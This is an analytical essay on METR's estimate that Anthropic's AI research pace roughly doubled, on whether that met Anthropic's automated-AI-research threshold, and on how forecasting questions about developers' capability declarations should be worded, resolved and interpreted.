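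METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how far it extends to messier work. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
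|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's informal judgement and is wider than the statistical confidence interval, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as a confidence interval.

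The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that progress has doubled. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including competitors' models distorts the comparison. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations.

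METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is substantially uncertain, but it could be far off without affecting the result, because the policy's test is only whether automation *plausibly* accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

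METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

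Public models are a poor substitute for this evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the internal models are added. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. Two weeks later, METR published evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

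One good reason to trust METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are less likely to read a result into ambiguous data when they expected a different one. But METR was working with Anthropic's data and index, and if these are misleading, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, which used the institute's own simulated network.

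### Is 1.9 a doubling?

Cotra wrote on 6 November that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so she relied on the same public evidence as other outsiders. Her reading is natural, because the pace had roughly doubled and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the increase.

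Taken literally, 1.9 falls just short of two. Treating METR's interval as a probability distribution (a lopsided bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its middle at 1.9) gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. That calculation ignores the choice of analysis, which affects the estimate more than statistical uncertainty does.

The baselines are a bigger problem for Cotra's reading. METR compared recent progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires double the *fastest* extended pace without significant help from AI, which is probably higher than the average. The policy also requires double the pace Anthropic would expect without such help, and METR thought some of the speed-up had other causes. On METR's central figures, the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, and AI contributed 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase,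 or 0.72. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by only about 1.6. For AI to double the pace on this measure, with the same 80 per cent share, the total would have to be about 2.7 times the old pace, near the top of METR's interval.

METR did not publish this calculation, which treats a rough guess of 80 per cent as a measurement. But it shows how two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether the observed pace met the threshold in October.

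The expected pace is easier to defend. The 1.9 figure covers a whole year, so it lags behind changes in pace. If the pace suddenly doubled on 1 January, then at the start of July the average over the previous twelve months would be only 1.5 times the old pace. If AI's contribution grew during the year, as METR's account of the causes suggests, the pace in October may have been faster than the year's average. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic claimed only that it expected a doubling, and it could reasonably expect one without having shown that it had already happened.

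### Why the FutureSearch question stayed open

The determination did not resolve FutureSearch's question on an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination. A Yes requires a statement that *a model* crosses one of Anthropic's next thresholds, or the activation of equivalent safeguards. On 25 November, two weeks after the second amendment, FutureSearch did not count a filing that named no model, and still put the probability of a Yes before the 21 May 2027 deadline at 78 per cent.

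The wording supports this reading. Anthropic expressly declined to base the determination on current models, and a day earlier it had reported in a card that its newest model had not met the threshold. If the filing counted as a statement about a model, nobody could tell which model it was about. Forecasters who had relied on the words "a model" would have good reason to object if FutureSearch ignored that wording after the event.

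One argument against this is that the question counts automated AI research among its thresholds, but Anthropic does not define that threshold model by model. The first route to meeting it concerns what "our models" could do together, and the second concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic therefore has little reason to make the kind of statement the question asks for, and FutureSearch itself observes that Anthropic increasingly assesses AI research across the whole company. Another argument is that the filing closely fits the question's title, since Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination" that it had met a capability threshold.

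FutureSearch's reading is better because the written criteria are more specific than the title and forecasters could see them in advance. Anthropic had already declared a threshold of the kind named in the title, so most of the uncertainty behind the 78 per cent was about what it would publish next and whether the wording would satisfy the criteria. A reader who saw only the title might conclude instead that there was a 22 per cent chance of Anthropic failing to declare any such threshold by May.

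FutureSearch considered safeguards the most probable route to a Yes resolution. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include more demanding tests of its models' alignment and its own safeguards, and "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical AI development work and having AI check the logs for threats. The company aims to have comprehensive monitoring by 1 January 2027 and a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. Its next risk report, due around February, would be an obvious place to describe the measures it has adopted.

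This route depends on the vaguest part of the criteria. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on a particular day and announced it. The new measures are projects it may complete gradually, and FutureSearch acknowledges that the company might describe them as policy updates or as progress towards its goals, without saying it had activated anything. Anthropic might also miss its nonbinding targets or change its terminology again.

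A Yes looks less likely on the other two thresholds. FutureSearch notes that Mythos 5.2 is still in Anthropic's lower tier for cybersecurity because it lacks autonomous, novel offensive capabilities, and that errors of scientific judgement keep it below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For a Yes on either, Anthropic would need a much more capable model and would have to make a statement about it before 21 May.

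On 30 November, after FutureSearch made this forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is not among the measures that the policy lists for this threshold, though a generous resolver might count it as an equivalent safeguard. It could even make Yes a little less likely, because Anthropic usually publishes its assessment of a model at release, and with fewer releases it would have fewer occasions to say that a model had crossed a threshold.

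### Early, on time or late?

The declaration was roughly on time when measured against the observed pace of progress. METR's best estimate for the year to October was close to a doubling, and Anthropic made its determination within two weeks of METR finishing its work. If the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the declaration was nearly four months late, but the researchers who had seen the most evidence thought it probably had not. The declaration may have been early under the stricter comparison with progress without AI.

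The determination looks later when measured against Anthropic's own expectations, which the policy also allows to count. In its private August report, the company thought it plausible that the factor was already above two. It would not have needed to foresee much more growth to expect a doubling, and it had forecasts for future models that outsiders have never seen. Anthropic may therefore have expected a doubling for some weeks or months before it said so. But its central estimate in August was still below two, and it thought even that was probably too high, so it is also believable that Anthropic honestly did not expect a doubling yet.

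A forecaster relying on the public August report would have had to revise their view a great deal after the declaration on 10 November. One who had followed the system cards would have seen Anthropic's estimate rise from at least 1.5, in September's Opus 5.5 card, to about 1.7, and would then have read "may imminently meet" on 2 November and METR's reports three days later. For that forecaster, the declaration contained little news about the pace of research, but it did show that Anthropic was willing to state the conclusion formally, and a question about a declaration depends on that willingness.

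The pause in releases adds little evidence about what Anthropic believes. It is costly and consistent with Anthropic taking its own determination seriously. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since 12 September, two months before the determination, so the pause may reflect that earlier position. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop Anthropic's researchers from using it to build the next one, and the threshold concerns that internal use.

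## How should a question that uses a declaration be written?

Before drafting any criteria, a question writer should decide whether the question is about what a developer says, what it believes, or what its model can do. Most disputes over ASL-3 came from questions that didn't specify which of these they meant. The choice depends on who will use the forecast and for what.

### Choosing the target

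*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, criticizes questions about AI for mostly serving a general understanding of the field. It argues that forecasts are more valuable when someone commissions them to inform a specific decision. When a question uses a declaration, the decision it is meant to inform usually determines what to ask about.

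A policy analyst in California may want to know when OpenAI will next treat a model as High, because OpenAI's framework then calls for particular safeguards and state law requires the company to follow its framework. A business that builds products on Claude may want advance warning of stricter filters. Both need to know about the declaration rather than whether the model is really dangerous, so a precautionary declaration matters to them as much as a confirmed one.

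An official deciding whether to tighten the screening of DNA orders needs to know whether models have the capability. A declaration is a poor substitute, since a cautious developer will make one for many models that lack it. One of the alternatives described below would serve the official better.

Belief matters to people who want to know whether a company is being candid or what it will do next, but it is the hardest of the three to resolve. Outsiders know that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up in August 2026 was just below two only because METR read the private report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A question about belief could resolve on such a team's report of the company's private view, but only if the company gives evaluators access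 and lets them publish.

A writer can also ask several overlapping questions and read the answers together. *Hurdles* recommends this for vague concepts, citing one forecaster who knew of at least five working definitions of human-level AI. It also notes that these questions take more work to write and that near-duplicates are dull to forecast.

### Clauses for a question about the act

The criteria should list the verbs that count. Manifold's question instead required a statement "without hedging", so traders had to argue about whether Anthropic's disclaimer was a hedge. A clearer version would have counted "has determined" and "meets", but not "cannot rule out" or "is treating as". Developers will use new phrases, so the criteria should also include a default, such as not counting anything short of a stated conclusion. They should also cover what happens if the developer later changes its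 mind, as Google DeepMind did about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The simplest rule is that the first qualifying statement resolves the question permanently.

Whether activating safeguards is enough should be handled in a separate question. If a writer accepts either a statement or safeguards, as FutureSearch does in its live question on Anthropic, the resolver should at least record which of them happened. The writer should also define "activated", for instance as meaning that the safeguards are in force for at least one model in use. FutureSearch suggests that Anthropic, as a newly public company, may be more careful about formal declarations because of liability. That would make vaguer wording more likely, as well as disputes over whether it had activated anything.

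Question writers can easily forget to say whether unreleased models count. Manifold's "dangerously ASL-3" markets excluded any model that had not reached at least a substantial group of outside testers by the deadline. That exclusion makes sense if the worry is what the public could do with a model, but much less sense for automated AI research, where the danger comes from the developer's own use. Anthropic's August risk report explicitly covers unreleased models. Statements about a whole company raise a similar problem, and the criteria should accept them whenever the threshold itself describes a company's rate of progress.

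The question should accept any document the developer publishes in its own name or files with a regulator, and allow news stories only as a way to find such documents. A narrower list may exclude the document that contains the answer. An expert who checked 100 of the machine-written questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues found three that needed annulling, all because a data source was unavailable. In two of them, the permitted sources had never published the required data. Similarly, a question restricted to system cards and newsroom posts would have missed Anthropic's determination in November 2026, which appeared in an amended prospectus. A broader list would admit press reports, which may omit the developer's hedges. Bosse and colleagues also found that their main AI resolver tended to take search snippets at face value, without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.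 The question should exclude interviews, since executives speak more loosely than their companies write. The resolver should save a copy of the document it relies on, because developers revise system cards and amend filings.

A question can date a declaration in at least four ways: by when the model finished training, when the developer made its decision, what date the assessment covers, or when the developer published the declaration. These dates can be months apart. Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July, so if it had contained a declaration, a question with a deadline of 31 July could have resolved either way, depending on which date counted. Outsiders can always check only the publication date. A writer who wants to use the decision date should add that the publication date applies if the developer doesn't disclose when it decided.

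Question writers have handled changes in the level itself worse than any other threat. They can cite the threshold by version and date, for example Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and keep a copy of the text, but only if the level has already been defined. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* quoted Anthropic's description of the level as "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems", so traders were partly guessing what Anthropic would later write.

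Mowshowitz chose a floating definition for his ASL-3 market on Manifold: if Anthropic clarified its terms, he would use the clarified version. A floating definition keeps a question up to date but lets the developer move the target. A saved copy stays put but may describe something the developer no longer assesses. The best compromise is probably a saved copy with a rule for successors:

- If the developer only renames the level, the question carries on under the new name.
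- If it redefines the level, a declaration under the new definition counts only if any model that met the new text would also have met the old one.
- If it drops the level and nothing passes that test, the resolver annuls the question.

Annulling the question if the developer drops the level makes forecasts easier to interpret than resolving it No, which some writers would prefer because the developer never made the declaration. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer drops the level, and a 50 per cent chance of a declaration if it doesn't. A forecaster should enter 50 per cent under the annulment rule, but 40 per cent under the No rule, which mixes a view about the model with a view about policy drafting. A short deadline also helps, because it leaves less time for revisions.

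The second rule in the list will need judgement. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions have changed from simple statements to more specific ones. The extra detail makes a saved text easier to apply, but it also makes a new definition less likely to fully contain the old one.

A question's criteria should specify who decides doubtful cases. Mowshowitz kept the decision for himself and reserved the right to modify the details "for clarity and intent". The ASL-4 market left the decision to Manifold's staff. A knowledgeable creator can deal sensibly with an announcement that no one foresaw, but traders then have to forecast the creator's decisions as well as the company's. A small panel, named in advance and barred from trading, is slower but more predictable.

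Before a question opens, writers can find many of its gaps by asking a few people to apply the draft independently to past declarations. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve each of 1,499 questions, and the agents disagreed on 131, about one in 11. If the testers disagree about the Opus 4 declaration, the draft needs another clause.

### Resolving on something other than the developer's word

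The most direct way to ask about capability is to save the threshold text and have a panel of experts judge whether a model meets it. Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, introduced an AI Forecasting Resolution Council for this kind of purpose, made up of researchers with technical expertise in AI. Such a council can rule on what somebody *could* do with existing technology even if nobody has tried. CBRN-3 calls for this kind of ruling, because it concerns whether a model could significantly help a hypothetical attacker. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of proposed questions, words many of them in terms of a council's judgement, but adds that this would need a council willing to make the effort.

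Besides taking effort, a panel might lean on the developer's declaration because it would not see the developer's unpublished tests. The question would then depend on the developer's act of declaring again. Asking the members to write down what they would have concluded without the declaration would limit this. The required level of confidence also matters. If the panel must be 95 per cent sure to resolve Yes, then No covers every view from near-certainty that the capability is absent to a 94 per cent chance that it is present. On platforms that allow it, resolving to the panel's median probability preserves far more information.

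A second option is to require confirmation by a named outside evaluator, which has become more practical since Anthropic opened itself to outside evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But "independent" has covered quite different arrangements, even between METR and Anthropic within ten weeks. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR, before the study of research acceleration appeared.

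| METR's publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, 1 September 2026 | Information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks; a few tests of METR's own over 10 working days | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
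| Research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Interviews and internal data gathered over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

If a developer can block an evaluator's findings, the lack of a published contradiction is weak evidence that the evaluator agreed with the developer's declaration, whether or not the developer blocked anything. The question's criteria should therefore require that the evaluator was free to publish its conclusion, even if it had to withhold the evidence.

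Evaluators also hedge. A question that required METR to "confirm" the research threshold would have been hard to resolve because METR used the word "plausible", much as Anthropic's disclaimer caused trouble for Manifold's traders. A question can use "more likely than not" as its standard if the criteria also state that "plausible" does not meet it.

The evaluator may also have nothing definite to confirm. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A saved copy of the threshold text gives the evaluator a claim to check, but evaluators don't have to answer forecasters' questions. The question writer should therefore choose an organisation that already works on the subject, such as SecureBio for biology or the AI Security Institute for cyberattacks, and name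 a fallback.

The third alternative, a specified trial result, is the most objective. A question might ask whether a randomised trial with at least 150 novices will find that those using a given model complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than those using only the internet. But nobody may run the trial. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a trial and a 40 per cent chance that it would find this effect, a question that resolves No without a trial should trade at 12 per cent. Readers could easily mistake the low price for scepticism about the model, when it mostly reflects doubt about funding. Annulling the question if there is no trial would raise the price to 40 per cent.

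Even then, a question that requires a statistically significant result may resolve No because the trial was too small. If the trial had as little statistical power as Active Site's, the question would resolve No about two times in three even if the model doubled the odds of success. A question could instead ask for the estimated size of the effect and its uncertainty interval, which avoids this problem but gives up the simple yes-or-no answer.

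The last option is to leave the declaration question as it is and pair it with a second: if the developer makes a declaration, will outsiders confirm it within a year? The first question gives policy analysts what they want, and the second shows everyone else how much to trust a declaration. The second should have three possible answers (confirmed, contradicted and no finding), because an evaluator's silence is not disagreement. *Hurdles* warns that forecasting another group's later judgement adds layers of indirection and extra work for the organisers. Forecasters may also wait two years for a score on the second question, or never get one if no declaration comes. For a level that people care about, the pair still seems the best of the four options, because it needs no new panel or trial and the declaration question is usually being asked anyway.

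### Three versions of one question

The versions below share most of their terms. Each names one developer and one threshold, uses a copy of the threshold text saved on the opening day, and runs for a year. A developer's statement counts if it appears in a document that the developer published or filed with a regulator, and it is dated by the document's publication date. A panel of three, named in advance, settles doubtful cases by majority vote.

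The strict version asks about a conclusion:

*Will the developer state that it has concluded that one of its models meets the threshold? If the threshold describes the company as a whole, a statement about the company counts. Statements that the developer cannot rule the threshold out, or is treating a model as if it had met it, do not count.*

The safeguards version asks about an action:

*Will the developer announce that the safeguards its framework attaches to the threshold are in force, for at least one model or across the company? Precautionary use counts. Plans, targets and partial measures do not.*

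The outside version is the second half of a pair:

*If the developer makes a declaration, precautionary or confirmed, will the named evaluator publish an official finding within the following year that the saved text is more likely than not satisfied (confirmed) or not satisfied (contradicted)? If there is no declaration, the resolver annuls the question.*

To test the questions, suppose each had opened shortly before one of three declarations, with SecureBio as the evaluator for the two on biology and METR for the one on research.

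| Version | Claude Opus 4, CBRN-3 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | Anthropic, automated AI research (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict assertion | No | No | Yes |
| Safeguards activated | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Outside confirmation | No finding | No finding | Open until 10 November 2027 |

The strict and safeguards versions have opposite answers in every column. In 2025 both companies applied safeguards without reaching a conclusion. In 2026 Anthropic reached a conclusion and, according to Zinner, was still "evaluating the implications". A reader who knew only that a declaration question resolved Yes could not tell which of these had happened.

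The Yes in the last column depends on the clause about the company as a whole. Without it, the strict version would stay open, as FutureSearch's question has. A reader who wants to know what existing models have done would need a different threshold text, because stricter rules about the announcement wouldn't help.

METR's reports of 5 November would not have settled the outside version even if they had come after the declaration, because a finding of "plausible" is not enough. Cotra's post arguing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would not have settled it either. She works at METR but was giving her own view, which is why the criteria require an *official* finding.

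The two entries of "no finding" are more informative than a bare No, though they could frustrate forecasters, who would have waited a year to learn that no one had checked. A resolver who counted the Active Site trial as a contradiction would be doing the evaluator's job, since the trial included no finding on either company's threshold.

### Reading an existing price

Most readers will come across a market that someone else wrote, often without several of these clauses. They should first work out the least the developer could do that would resolve the question Yes. If activating safeguards as a precaution is enough, the price mainly reflects how cautious traders expect the company to be. If the criteria require an unhedged conclusion, the price can be low even when many people believe the model is dangerous. Once the developer has made an announcement, the price may depend more on how traders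 expect the resolver to interpret it than on the model.

Prices on different questions can be combined if their criteria fit together. Suppose that the safeguards version above trades at 80 per cent, the strict version at 15, and "confirmed" in the outside version, which is conditional on a declaration, at 20. If nearly every declaration would come with safeguards, the chance that the developer declares the capability and an evaluator confirms it is about 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.2). That is closer to a lower bound on the chance of the capability than to an estimate of it, because a model may have the capability without anyone testing it properly. To estimate that chance from the 80 per cent, a reader has to guess how often the developer would take the same precaution with a model that lacks the capability.

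Markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI) show a similar gap. The Information reported that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of *announcing* AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold put the chance that AGI would *arise* before 2036 at about 50 per cent. If 2036 was about ten years away and the chance was the same every year, the Manifold estimate implies roughly 7 per cent a year for any developer in the world. An announcement by one company therefore looked about twice as likely in that year as the arrival of AGI. The traders were different people using different definitions, and AGI may well be more likely in later years than in earlier ones, which would make the gap wider. Both prices can still be reasonable, since a company can announce AGI before most people would agree that it has arrived.

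The amount of trading also matters. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the latest OpenAI model in one week. Manifold's market on an unhedged ASL-3 announcement had a total volume of 1,845 units of play money after the release of Opus 4, when the site was giving each new user 1,000. The ASL-4 market had nine traders and a volume of 286. One new user with a firm opinion could have moved either price a long way.
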